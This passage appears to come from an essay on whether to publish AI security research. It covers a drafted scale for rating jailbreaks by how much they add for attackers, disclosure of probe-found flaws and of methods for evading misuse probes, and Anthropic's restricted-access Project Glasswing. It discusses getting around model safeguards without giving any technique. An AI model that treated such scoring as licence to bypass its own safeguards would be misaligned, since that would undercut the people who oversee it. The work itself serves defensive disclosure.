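How much a particular release adds to what attackers can already do is a better guide to whether to publish it than the type of research. Anthropic has drafted a scale for judging this in jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The scale scores jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easy they are to obtain. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the scoring stops there. For example, a jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before the flaw was known, but it gives attackers nothing new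 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On such a scale, the published steering vectors would score close to zero for added capability. Three other kinds of result would deserve more care:

- If a researcher runs a probe over real projects and confirms unknown flaws, the maintainers should get the list before anyone else, as with flaws found in any other way.
- A detector that reliably picked out unannounced security fixes among ordinary commits would help attackers immediately, while the defence, faster updates for millions of users, would take much longer. Maintainers and distributors of software should hear about it first.
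- A working method for evading a company's misuse probe should go to that company before publication. Anthropic already runs a programme through which researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

In all three cases, a delay gives someone time to act, but delaying publication of the vulnerability direction wouldn't, because there is no repair to prepare.

### Project Glasswing restricts a model instead of a finding

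Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Withholding a model works better than withholding a vector, because an outsider can recompute a vector in minutes, while training a comparable model takes enormous resources. The model's weights also stay on computers the company controls.

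In the earlier calculation with 100 flaws, restricted access raises $p_d$ while keeping $p_a$ low. If defenders find 90% of the flaws, attackers find 10% and every repair arrives in time, attackers have one usable flaw on average, compared with nine if they had the same model. If only half of the repairs arrive in time, the averages rise to 5.5 and 49.5. Restricted access therefore helps even when repairs are slow, but only until attackers get a model of similar strength.

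But many defenders also have to wait for access. A volunteer who maintains a small library gets none unless a partner organisation takes an interest in the library, even though volunteers often have the least help. The company also decides who counts as a defender.

Anthropic later divided access by task. Anthropic (2026) released one model as Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards, and as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Forrester lists the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers as the users of Mythos 5. With Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, everyone could search source code for flaws, so both the volunteer maintainer and anyone who wanted to attack the library gained a tool that had been largely reserved for selected partners.
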